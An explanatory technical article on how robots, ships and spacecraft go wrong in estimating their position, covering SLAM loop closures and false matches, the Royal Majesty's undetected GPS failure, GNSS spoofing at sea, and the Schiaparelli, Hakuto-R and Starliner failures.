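Mur-Artal and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM on KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car driven mostly through residential streets, with ground truth from GPS and a laser scanner. Sequence 09 covers an area of about 465 by 568 metres and returns to its starting area at the end. They tried several ways of handling the closure within a single run:

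| Correction on KITTI 09 | Absolute trajectory error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| No loop closure | 48.77 m | none |
| Bundle adjustment alone, 20 rounds | 49.90 m | 14.6 s |
| Bundle adjustment alone, 100 rounds | 18.82 m | 72.2 s |
| Pose graph | 8.36 m | 0.5 s |
| Pose graph, then 20 rounds of bundle adjustment | 7.22 m | 13.4 s |

Bundle adjustment alone did badly because the drifted path was too far from the correct one for it to converge. Optimizing the pose graph removed most of the error in half a second. But the loop was visible in only a few frames, and the system sometimes missed it. The published errors come from runs in which the system detected the loop, so they show how much closing the loop helps when it is detected.

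Sequence 08 has no loops, and ORB-SLAM's error on it was 46.58 metres before bundle adjustment and 46.68 metres after. Returning to a place does not always correct the path either. In a recording from an Oxford college campus, the robot drove around one large loop in opposite directions, and the system found no match because the camera's views differed.

Newer systems use neural networks that predict camera positions and a three-dimensional scene directly from images, but they still need loop closures. One such network, VGGT, can process only about 60 images at once on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) splits longer recordings into overlapping batches and joins the resulting maps. On nine indoor recordings with ground truth from a motion-capture system, its average error was 4.1 centimetres, about 23% lower than the previous version's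 and the lowest among systems that were not given the camera's calibration. With calibration, an earlier learned system, MASt3R-SLAM, averaged 3.0 centimetres. ORB-SLAM3, also with calibration, had an error of 1.7 centimetres on one desk recording but produced no usable result on five of the nine.

Long outdoor routes are still much harder. *SwiftVGGT* (2025) compares learned systems on KITTI sequences 11 to 20 and reports average errors of 55 metres for DPV-SLAM, 35 for DROID-SLAM and 27 for VGGT-Long. All three were off by more than 100 metres on one of the sequences. Some of the reference positions came from another mapping system, so these figures are less reliable than those for sequence 09. *VGGT-Long* (2025) shows that joining batches and closing loops lets a learned system complete kilometre-long routes on which the underlying network runs out of memory.

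Each join between batches can introduce a small scale error. *Scale Anchoring via Implicit Semantics and Sequence-Consistent Loop Closure for VGGT-Based SLAM* (2026) points out that these errors can become large in total over a long route, even when every pair of neighbouring maps appears well aligned. It also finds that recognising the right place does not guarantee a good correction, because the network may reconstruct the revisited scene at a scale that does not fit the existing map.

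### Places that look alike

Offices, hotels and warehouses contain many places that look almost identical. A robot can mistake one for another and add a false link to its pose graph. This problem is known as *perceptual aliasing*. *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as arguably the main cause of failure in mapping systems. Cadena and colleagues consider some false links unavoidable where places look alike.

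Suppose the robot on the square path has stopped 3 metres east of its start, in front of a door identical to the one there, and its odometry is exactly right. A false match adds a link that places the robot back at the start. The adjustment moves each leg by 0.75 metres, which bends an accurate path and puts the robot's estimated position 3 metres from its true one. The calculation finishes normally because a least-squares adjustment finds the best compromise between its links, whether or not they are correct.

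Whether the remaining disagreement between the links might expose the false match depends on how far the robot has travelled. If each leg is uncertain by 0.3 metres, four legs are uncertain by 0.6 metres in total, and a 3-metre correction is five times that. After 100 such legs the total uncertainty is 3 metres, so the same correction is no larger than the uncertainty. Olivastri and colleagues identify this weakness in their own test for new closures. On a long path with no earlier closures, the optimiser can spread a false correction so thinly that every link passes. The test is therefore weakest after a long stretch without a closure, when the robot most needs a correction.

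Repeated matches do not prove that the robot has returned to a known place either. If it drives past a row of desks identical to one it mapped earlier, image after image will match, and all the matches will imply the same wrong position. Requiring three keyframes to agree removes isolated mistakes but offers little protection against this kind of error. Lajoie and colleagues stress that perceptual aliasing, in which different places look alike, produces many false closures that agree with each other.

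Maggio and Carlone encountered the problem in an office with similar cubicles. The image search alone produced false closures, and the reconstruction diverged. They added a check that uses one of VGGT's internal layers to test whether two images show overlapping parts of a scene. The check let them loosen the search threshold, and the system found four closures in the office, none false. In an apartment, the number of closures rose from zero to nine. These are small numbers from three recordings, but they show that better verification can increase recall as well as precision.

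A robot can also check each match against its recent positions. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) tests this on an indoor route where window blinds had changed the appearance of the rooms. When the system used image search alone, its position estimate repeatedly jumped to a similar-looking part of the map. When it also used its accumulated position estimate, it stayed close to the true position. This was a single selected case, and the method depends on the accumulated estimate being roughly right.

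### Precision and recall

A missed match leaves the drift unchanged, and a later match may still correct it, but a false match can damage accurate parts of the map. It can even corrupt the entire map, according to *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026). Designers therefore usually accept low recall in return for high precision. Campos and colleagues report that the standard checks on visual-word matches raise precision to 100% but reduce recall to 30–40%.

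Low recall also causes problems. Missed matches often left two copies of the same area in the map, so ORB-SLAM3's developers redesigned the matching checks. The older method waited for three consecutive new images to match. The new one first checks a possible match against keyframes already in the map, so it can often accept a true match without waiting.

Place-recognition benchmarks often report *recall at 1*, the share of query images for which the top search result is correct. *UniLoop* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods on street images from many cities. Its own method scored 90.1%, the best method scored 91.6%, and NetVLAD, a widely used older method, scored 54.5%. Recall at 1 does not penalise a system for proposing a match in a place the robot has never visited, so it gives little information about false closures.

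A stricter measure is the highest recall a system can reach while accepting no false matches. On a test with about 150,000 true pairs and 180,000 false ones, UniLoop's verifier reached 52%, and SALAD, an image-search method, reached 25%. UniLoop's result depended on training with false pairs that look alike. Without that training, its fine-tuned verifier scored zero because false pairs were among those it rated most confidently. Average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, hardly reflected this failure. It was 94.2% without the extra training and 95.6% with it.

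### Deciding which closures to trust

A pose graph keeps each loop closure as a separate link, so the optimiser can discard one that later looks wrong. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) notes that a filter cannot do this because it has already merged past measurements into its estimate.

*Switchable constraints*, which Sünderhauf and Protzel introduced in 2012, give each closure a switch s between 0 and 1. If E is the closure's squared error, weighted by its certainty, the closure adds this to the cost:

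s²E + λ(1 − s)²

The second term is a penalty for turning the closure off, and λ sets its size. As *AEROS* (2021) explains, without the penalty the optimiser would turn off every closure, true or false. For a given E, the best setting is s = λ/(λ + E). A closure that fits perfectly keeps s = 1, while one with an error nine times λ gets s = 0.1, which cuts its weight in the adjustment to 1%. With many switches, the problem becomes harder to solve, and some false closures may keep enough weight to distort the map.

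*Pairwise consistency* tests whether two closures agree. The closures and the odometry between them form a circuit, and the measured movements around it should lead back to the starting point. *LAMP* (2020), a system for mapping underground spaces, records which pairs pass this test and keeps the largest group in which every pair passes. *Kimera* (2019) first checks each closure against the odometry alone. If three closures imply that the robot has drifted by about 0.8 metres and two imply 6 metres, the group of three is kept. But if the robot has driven past a look-alike place and collected five false matches that agree, the test keeps the false group instead. The test also compares only two closures at a time, and *Minimum Cost Multicuts for Incorrect Landmark Edge Detection in Pose-graph SLAM* (2022) notes that it does not check whether all of them fit together.

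The same idea can help verify a single closure. *Loop Closure via Maximal Cliques in 3D LiDAR-Based SLAM* (2026) looks for the largest consistent set of matching points between two laser maps. This search confirmed some closures that the usual method, repeated random sampling, missed.

Graduated non-convexity uses a cost function that counts a closure's squared error only up to a fixed limit, so a closure with an error beyond that limit no longer affects the map. This function is hard to minimise because an optimiser that starts from a badly drifted path may settle on a solution that ignores the true closures. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) avoids the need for a good starting path. It solves a smoother version of the problem first, then restores the limit in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution.

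Olivastri and colleagues compared several methods on pose graphs from real recordings, to which they added false closures between randomly chosen poses. They counted a run as successful if its absolute trajectory error was below 0.75 metres, and did not use the average error because it can rank failures misleadingly. For example, if an optimiser collapses the 10-metre square to a single point, the error at the corners is only 7.1 metres, while a path that spreads outward can have an error of any size.

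The table shows the percentage of successful runs, out of 40 for flat maps and 30 for three-dimensional ones. At the 50% level, there were as many false closures as true ones. RRR is an older method that tests groups of closures for consistency, and TACO is Olivastri and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Flat, 10% false | Flat, 50% false | 3D, 10% false | 3D, 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
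| Graduated non-convexity | 100 | 92.5 | 100 | 43 |
| RRR | 40 | 0 | 90 | 63 |
| TACO | 100 | 90 | 97 | 83 |

Switchable constraints did best overall and still succeeded in 87% of flat runs when 90% of the loop closures were false. But when 50% were false, they took 3.6 seconds to process each new closure on flat maps, and graduated non-convexity took 23 seconds. TACO took about 0.05 seconds because it tests each closure on a small part of the graph and periodically rechecks the last ten it accepted.

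Even a few false closures can matter a lot. That recheck lowered the share of true closures TACO kept on flat maps from about 95% to about 90%, but raised its success rate at the 50% level from 67.5% of runs to 90%. Another method, Max-Mixture, succeeded in just 2.5% of runs at that level, mainly because it discarded too many true closures to correct the drift.

Random false closures are easier to detect than those a real building produces, because they rarely agree with each other. In *ROVER*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several robust optimisers on a recording from a hotel, where the false closures came from real images and had passed a geometric check. The optimisers failed to recover the path. Lajoie and colleagues had earlier addressed this problem by adding a term to the objective function that favours accepting or rejecting related closures together. Their method produced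 correct maps even when half the closures were false and strongly correlated, but it was slow.

ROVER instead tests each closure by its effect on the path. It runs the adjustment with the new link, aligns the result with the earlier path, and rejects the closure if the two differ too much. A true closure should change the path smoothly, while a false one is more likely to distort it. But a true closure after a long drift also changes the path a lot, so the threshold must allow for the size of the area and the odometry's stated uncertainty. If that uncertainty is too small, as in the overconfident filter, the robot may reject a true closure that would have corrected its position.

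## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A navigator who identifies a buoy does the same job as a robot that recognises a known place, and can make the same mistakes. On 10 June 1995 the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* mistook one buoy for another and then disregarded several true signs of where they were. The ship ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from the position shown on the bridge displays. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the damage at about $2 million and the lost revenue at about $5 million. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured.

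### From Bermuda to Nantucket

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June. Its GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to the autopilot, which followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, a system that uses radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile.

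At 12:52 the antenna cable separated from the antenna enough to interrupt the GPS signal. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and was permanently lost by 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, using heading from the gyrocompass and speed from the ship's log. The investigators took these times from an automatic recorder on the bridge that received course and speed from the GPS unit. For the rest of the voyage, the recorder printed courses of 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336.

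A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track. The NTSB estimates that the wind-driven current alone could have moved it about 8 miles a day, and the wind also pushed on the tall superstructure. An error of 17 miles in 33 hours averages about half a knot, or 26 centimetres per second. The autopilot kept the calculated position on the programmed track the whole time.

### Warnings from the receiver

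The receiver detected the failure. In tests after the accident, breaking the antenna circuit put it into dead-reckoning mode within two to three seconds. It then gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. The receiver also closed an electrical switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

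The receiver's small screen showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. These letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the coordinates looked the same as before. Officers on all three watches read coordinates from this screen to plot the ship's position every hour, and all testified that they did not see the letters.

The officers had seen the letters on earlier voyages, when buildings or the ship's own structure blocked the GPS antenna for a few minutes. The position usually jumped then, and the autopilot sounded a loud alarm. The NTSB thinks the officers came to rely on that alarm and stopped paying attention to the letters. On this voyage the alarm did not sound, so they had no reason to suspect the GPS.

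### A fallback with the same output

The receiver also marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The receiver's manufacturer, Raytheon, assumed any equipment using the data would check the mark. The industry standard for exchanging such data had no code for a receiver in dead-reckoning mode, so Raytheon's receiver kept sending the code for GPS.

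A receiver that could not use compass and speed inputs would have been safer here. When the testers disconnected those inputs as well as the antenna, the transmitted position froze, and the autopilot was designed to raise an alarm if the position stopped changing. With the compass and speed log connected, the receiver produced a smoothly moving position in the usual format, and the autopilot accepted it.

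This is a *silent fallback*, in which a system replaces a failed source with a worse one but the output looks the same to whatever uses it. Dead reckoning was a reasonable backup for a short interruption, but it was dangerous to treat its output as a satellite position for 33 hours.

### A comparison between two copies

The autopilot had a check that should have caught a bad position. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared this with the receiver's, and it sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But it used the same compass and speed log as the receiver. If x is the last position from the receiver, v the velocity measured aboard and c the extra velocity from wind and current, then after a time t:

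receiver's position = x + v t

autopilot's prediction = x + v t

actual movement = (v + c) t

The difference between the first two is zero for any value of c. The alarm would have stayed silent even if the officers had set the limit to 10 metres. This is a *dependent check*, which compares an estimate with something derived from the same source, as the robot in the corridor did with its own map.

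The autopilot also restarted its own calculation from the receiver's position whenever the two positions agreed. The check therefore tested only the disagreement that had built up since the last accepted position, so an error that grew slowly enough could pass every time. An attacker who sends false signals can exploit the same weakness.

The officers' own checks also depended on the receiver. They plotted hourly positions on a paper chart, but took the coordinates from the GPS screen. The master visited the bridge several times and compared the chart with the map on the radar display. Both showed positions from the GPS unit, so they agreed. The NTSB concludes that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

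Loran-C was independent of GPS, and it showed the correct position when the crew consulted it after the grounding. The officers expected the two to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the US coast. Even an alarm that allowed a 2-mile difference between them would have gone off about four hours after the cable failed, if the ship drifted at its average rate. But the autopilot could accept only one position source at a time and could not compare them.

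The chief officer testified that he did compare the two, at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS one. This is hard to believe, because by then the ship was probably about 14 miles off, to the west. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned during the voyage, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

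### Buoys, lights and shallow water

The BA buoy marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when he expected the buoy to appear, and at the expected distance and bearing. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from confirming by eye that it was the buoy. When the master telephoned, the chief officer said that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but did not mention that he had not seen it.

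The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. Given its average rate of drift, the ship was by then about 15 miles west-southwest of its calculated position, so the AR buoy appeared almost exactly where BA should have been. The NTSB considers this match a coincidence. As in the false loop closures described earlier, the buoy matched the estimate because two places looked alike. The flashing patterns of the two buoys' lights would have distinguished them.

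The second officer took over at 20:00 and did not find the next buoy, BB, but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master had asked about the buoys to verify the ship's position independently, but the second officer's answer was based on the GPS position.

Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that proved to be on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them. Later they reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. Two fishing crews also noticed the ship in the wrong place and tried to call it by radio. The NTSB thinks his failure to respond was reasonable, partly because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. Because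 his estimate was wrong, a correct warning seemed to be meant for another ship.

The depth sounder could have revealed the error without any judgement about lights or buoys. Its alarm was normally set to go off at less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting used in harbour to avoid constant alarms. The NTSB calculates that the 3-metre setting might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded at 22:25.

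### The Board's recommendations

The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the signs he had, inadequate training and poor design of the bridge system. It recommended that bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them, and alert the crew to large differences or invalid data. It also recommended that critical alarms continue until somebody silences them, and that the data standard identify positions obtained by dead reckoning. It advised the cruise line to train its officers in the equipment and require them to verify positions with landmarks, depth soundings and other sources.

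It also called for a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers work through how each part could fail and what the rest of the system would then do. They should repeat the analysis once the final equipment is known, because the receiver and the autopilot each behaved as designed and the fault arose from combining them. A practical test would be to disconnect the antenna on the finished bridge and see whether an officer at the console notices. The testers would have to leave the compass and speed log connected, because otherwise the position would freeze and the alarm would sound.

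### Measuring whether a position can be trusted

*Integrity monitoring* is the branch of satellite navigation concerned with warning users when a position is not safe to use. One common method uses extra satellites. A receiver must find four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its clock. With four satellites, it can find a position that fits every signal exactly, even if one signal is wrong. With five, the signals can be inconsistent, so the receiver finds the position that fits them best and measures how far each signal departs from it. If the total discrepancy is larger than ordinary noise would explain, the receiver raises an alarm. With six, it can also leave out one satellite at a time to find the faulty signal.

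Small faults can pass this test, so the receiver also calculates how large an undetected error could be. The *protection level* is a distance from the calculated position within which the true position should lie, except with a very small stated probability. It depends on where the satellites are in the sky and on the errors the designers assume. If the protection level exceeds the *alert limit*, the largest error that is safe for the task, the receiver must warn the user, even if the actual error is small. The *time to alert* is the longest delay allowed between the error becoming unsafe and the warning.

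Suppose a ship near a shoal has an alert limit of 25 metres and a time to alert of 10 seconds. A protection level of 15 metres is within the limit, but if the superstructure blocks some satellites and the level rises to 40 metres, the officers need another way to fix their position. To test the monitor, engineers can add known errors to simulated signals, time the warnings, and count missed and false alarms.

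At the *Royal Majesty*'s average rate of drift, its error would have passed 25 metres after about a minute and a half. The receiver had chirped well before then, but the officers didn't learn of the problem until 33 hours later. To be useful, a time to alert must therefore include the delay before the warning reaches whoever is steering. Checking redundant satellites against each other can also fail, because an attacker who imitates all of them can make the false signals agree.

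### Later ships

Louder alarms do not solve the problem if the crew misunderstands them. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (SHK, 2025) describes a ferry whose GPS receiver developed a fault at 02:00 on 22 October 2023. Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems for ten minutes during a change of watch, and the crew acknowledged them without taking further action. The departing officer knew that one receiver had lost its signal and assumed his replacement knew this too, but the replacement thought the fault affected only one radar. A second receiver was working, but the electronic chart continued to estimate the ship's position by dead reckoning.

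The ferry struck a shoal at 05:13, carried on, and ran hard aground 11 minutes later. An hour after that, a rescue coordinator told the master that the ship appeared to be on a shoal. The master replied that his chart display showed the ship in water 30 metres deep.

Extra receivers do not help either if every display uses the faulty one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* concerns a ship with three GPS units. One began giving wrong positions, which appeared on the electronic chart and radars. The pilot carried a portable navigation unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors, according to MarineLink. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef before the pilot noticed that a navigation light showed red, which marks the danger zone. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance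 on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* adds that the ship had entered the red zone about 15 minutes earlier.

The *Royal Majesty*'s calculated position never jumped, but GPS interference can make a position error much more visible. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports a tracking company's conclusion that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. Before the grounding, the ship's broadcast position made large jumps and at one point was some 80 kilometres inland, according to *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025). The broadcast track does not establish what the officers saw. *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (Inside GNSS) reports that the shipping company has not publicly confirmed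 the cause.

Ships' bridges have also come to depend on satellite signals in more ways since 1995. The Royal Institute of Navigation's *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety* finds that radars, radios and other equipment often have satellite connections they do not need for their main function. One bad signal can therefore disrupt several of the instruments an officer might use to check it. In March 2026, the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* reported disruption to about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman.

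## Three spacecraft that misjudged their altitude or stage of flight

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had 33 hours to notice their mistake, but a lander descending to Mars or the Moon has minutes, and its software must select which readings to use without human help. In 2016, a Mars lander switched off its engines 3.7 kilometres above the ground. In 2019, a capsule on its way to the International Space Station missed an engine firing because its mission clock was about 11 hours fast. In 2023, a Moon lander slowed almost to a stop about 5 kilometres up and stayed there until its propellant ran out.

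### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli module to practise landing on Mars. An *inertial measurement unit* measured its acceleration and rotation. The software added up the rotation to estimate the craft's attitude, or the direction it was pointing. This is dead reckoning applied to angles. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the craft's axis. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of an independent inquiry into the crash on 19 October 2016. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) adds the altitudes at which the parachute opened and the heat shield was released.

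| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at about 12 km. Within about two seconds, the rotation sensor reaches its limit. |
| 14:46:03 | The craft drops its heat shield at 7.8 km. |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on. |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar even though a consistency check has failed. |
| 14:46:49 | The craft releases its parachute and back shell. |
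| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start. |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at about 3.7 km. |
| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 m/s. |

A rotation sensor can measure only up to some maximum rate. As the parachute filled, Schiaparelli swung faster than that, and the sensor set a flag indicating that it was *saturated*. While the flag was set, the software treated the craft as turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second. The saturation lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). By the end, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

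The engineers had believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. If it had, the error would have been about 2.5 degrees at the same average rate. The inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The swinging soon died down, and the craft descended normally for almost a minute with the wrong attitude estimate. The error began to matter when the radar switched on, because the software calculated altitude from

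h = r cos α

where r is the distance measured by the radar and α is the estimated angle between the radar's axis and straight down. The true angle was close to zero. With α at 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 5 kilometres becomes an altitude of −4.8 kilometres.

A consistency check did detect that the changes in speed and altitude given by the radar disagreed with those given by the inertial unit for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a radar fault, and the software did not check whether the attitude was wrong. The designers had also reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar, so they programmed the software to use it anyway once a time limit expired.

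The calculated altitude was now far below the height at which the craft was supposed to release its parachute, so it released it. The software then had to decide when to stop the thrusters. It did this when the craft's energy, calculated from its altitude and vertical speed, fell below a set value. Per kilogram, that energy is

E = g h + v²/2

At a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres, the calculated altitude would have been about −3.6 kilometres. For E to be positive in Martian gravity, the craft would have had to be falling faster than 160 metres per second. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds, the shortest time allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. While still falling, the craft switched on the equipment meant for use on the surface.

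### The missing plausibility limit

A *plausibility limit* restricts an estimate to values that are physically possible, or restricts how fast it can change. Schiaparelli had no such limit on its altitude. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several for future landers:

- Altitude cannot be negative.
- Altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- Downward acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity.
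- Altitude and acceleration should roughly match the values planned for that time.

The report also recommends a check on attitude. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky.

Rejecting negative altitudes would have caught this error, but not every error of the same kind. If the attitude estimate had been wrong by 60 degrees, the software would have halved every altitude but left it positive. Comparing the altitude with the planned timeline or the inertial unit might still have revealed such an error.

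Detecting an impossible altitude is also useful only if the software has a fallback. The inquiry believed that Schiaparelli could have landed even after the saturation by using its radar to measure its tilt from the vertical, but the software had no backup mode that did this.

### Hakuto-R above the crater

The Japanese company ispace launched its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in December 2022. The lander's software estimated altitude from an inertial unit and compared this with readings from a laser rangefinder. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023 (ispace, 2023) and was due to touch down at about 01:43.

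The inertial and laser altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, according to SpaceNews. The ground there dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the laser reading rose by the same amount. The gap between the reading and the software's estimate was larger than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the working rangefinder as faulty and stopped using it.

The lander completed its planned braking and was upright, moving at less than 1 metre per second. It estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second. The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The company's statement does not explain the rest, though an inertial estimate would be expected to drift once it stopped receiving corrections.

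The software rejected the reading by design. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company had wanted "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The American company Draper developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

### How a gate locks in an error

Rejecting a reading that is too far from the prediction is called *innovation gating*. A common version rejects readings whose normalised innovation squared, described earlier for the mapping robot, exceeds a limit. For a single altitude reading, this is the same as limiting the innovation to a fixed number of standard deviations.

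Suppose a lander's altitude estimate has a stated uncertainty of 40 metres and its altimeter has an uncertainty of 30 metres. The innovation, which is the difference between the altimeter reading and the predicted reading, should typically be about 50 metres (the square root of 40² + 30²). A gate set at three times that rejects any reading more than 150 metres from the prediction. The lander is descending at a steady 50 metres per second when it crosses a cliff where the ground drops by 3,000 metres.

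| Time after last reading before the cliff | Predicted altitude | Altimeter reading | Innovation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6,000 m | 6,000 m | 0 m | Accepted |
| 1 s | 5,950 m | 8,950 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |
| 2 s | 5,900 m | 8,900 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |
| 60 s | 3,000 m | 6,000 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |
| 120 s | 0 m | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |

A rejected reading does not change the estimate, so the next reading's innovation is just as large, and the gate rejects that reading too. Without the gate, the first reading past the cliff would have moved the estimate by 1,920 metres, and ten readings would have reduced the error to about 160 metres. But if the ground had been flat and the altimeter had started reading 3,000 metres too high, the same ten readings would have made a correct estimate wrong.

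The gate widens as the filter's uncertainty grows between accepted readings, but this can take too long. The gate reaches 3,000 metres after about 17 minutes if the filter allows for a speed error of 1 metre per second, but takes nearly three hours if it allows for only 0.1 metres per second. An overconfident filter, like the mapping robot's, worsens the lock-in because its gate is too narrow.

A filter can also reject an otherwise accurate reading because it arrives late, as *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns. If a craft is falling at 100 metres per second, a reading that arrives two seconds late will be about 200 metres out, enough to fail the 150-metre gate.

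The cliff in this example changes the lander's height above the ground but not its path. A filter with a terrain map could have predicted the jump and accepted the reading, but only if its estimate of the lander's horizontal position was accurate enough to tell when the lander was crossing the rim.

### Recovering from a wrong rejection

On both landers, the software found that a distance sensor disagreed with an estimate based on inertial measurements. The sensor was right each time. The designers had prepared for a faulty sensor and a correct estimate, but not for the reverse. Schiaparelli's software combined the correct distance with a wrong attitude and did not check the resulting altitude. A check in Hakuto-R's software rejected the correct distance.

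Neither "always use the sensor" nor "always use the estimate" is a safe rule. Hakuto-R permanently rejected its rangefinder, and it might have been saved by using the rangefinder again after a time limit, as Schiaparelli did with its radar. Permanent rejection would not have saved Schiaparelli, because it needed the radar to land.

Zero was a reasonable altitude for Hakuto-R at the scheduled landing time, so a limit on altitude alone would not have caught the error at first. But the lander then kept descending without touching anything. If it had been at ground level, a minute's descent at 1 metre per second would have put it 60 metres underground.

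One remedy is to widen the gate after repeated rejections. A random glitch is unlikely to produce ten readings in a row that agree with each other and fall at the rate the lander is descending. After such a run, the software could increase the uncertainty of its estimate. In the example above, raising it from 40 metres to 1,000 would widen the gate to just over 3,000 metres, so the next reading would pass and correct nearly all of the error.

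A broken altimeter can also give a steady series of wrong readings, so the software needs some other evidence, such as a second altimeter or the expected time of touchdown, before it accepts the readings again. It also has to act while enough propellant remains.

A NASA technical bulletin (2020) recommends related safeguards for spacecraft filters. Operators should be able to override the test that rejects readings, and to reset the covariance without changing the estimate. The spacecraft should also keep a backup record of its trajectory that measurements have not altered, so that the filter can restart from it. Operators can use these commands only if they notice the problem and can reach the craft in time. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, which is too long for operators to intervene during a landing.

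Another remedy is to keep several hypotheses. The software could run one filter for the case where the altimeter has failed and another for the case where the altimeter is right and the old estimate is wrong, then compare each filter's predictions with what happens next. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that the altimeter has failed. A minute after the predicted touchdown, the lander still has not detected contact with the ground, which would happen only 1% of the time if the altimeter had failed and the old estimate were correct. If the lack of contact is certain under the other hypothesis, the probability of a failed altimeter falls to about 8%.

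The lander still has only one set of engines, so the software may have to choose how fast to descend before the evidence is clear. A slow descent makes sense if the ground is close but wastes propellant if it is 5 kilometres away. Tolker-Nielsen proposes a simpler version for Mars landers, in which the software cross-checks acceleration, rotation, radar and time, and has a "parallel logic" for landing safely when some of these are unreliable.

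### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule misjudged its stage of flight on its first trip to orbit, which it made without a crew on 20 December 2019. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) describes the flight from the viewpoint of NASA's flight directors. Programs called sequencers ran the mission, starting each action when a condition was met, such as a distance, an altitude or a time.

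The Atlas V rocket left the capsule on a path that required one more engine firing to reach a stable orbit. This burn was due 31 minutes after liftoff, according to SpaceNews, and the capsule timed it with a clock that should have started from zero at liftoff. The capsule set this clock from the rocket's computer, but NASA explains that it did so before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. The clock therefore started about 11 hours early.

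When the burn was due, the clock showed about 11 and a half hours. The software calculated that the time for the burn had passed, so it skipped the burn. Meanwhile, the thrusters used up propellant holding the capsule in a precise alignment at the wrong time.

This error stayed constant. The clock ran at the right speed from the wrong starting point, so timing a minute or an hour of the flight would not have revealed the problem. But the capsule's guidance software also calculated where the rocket had left it and what burn it needed to reach orbit. Comparing those calculations with the clock could have revealed that a burn supposedly hours in the past had not happened.

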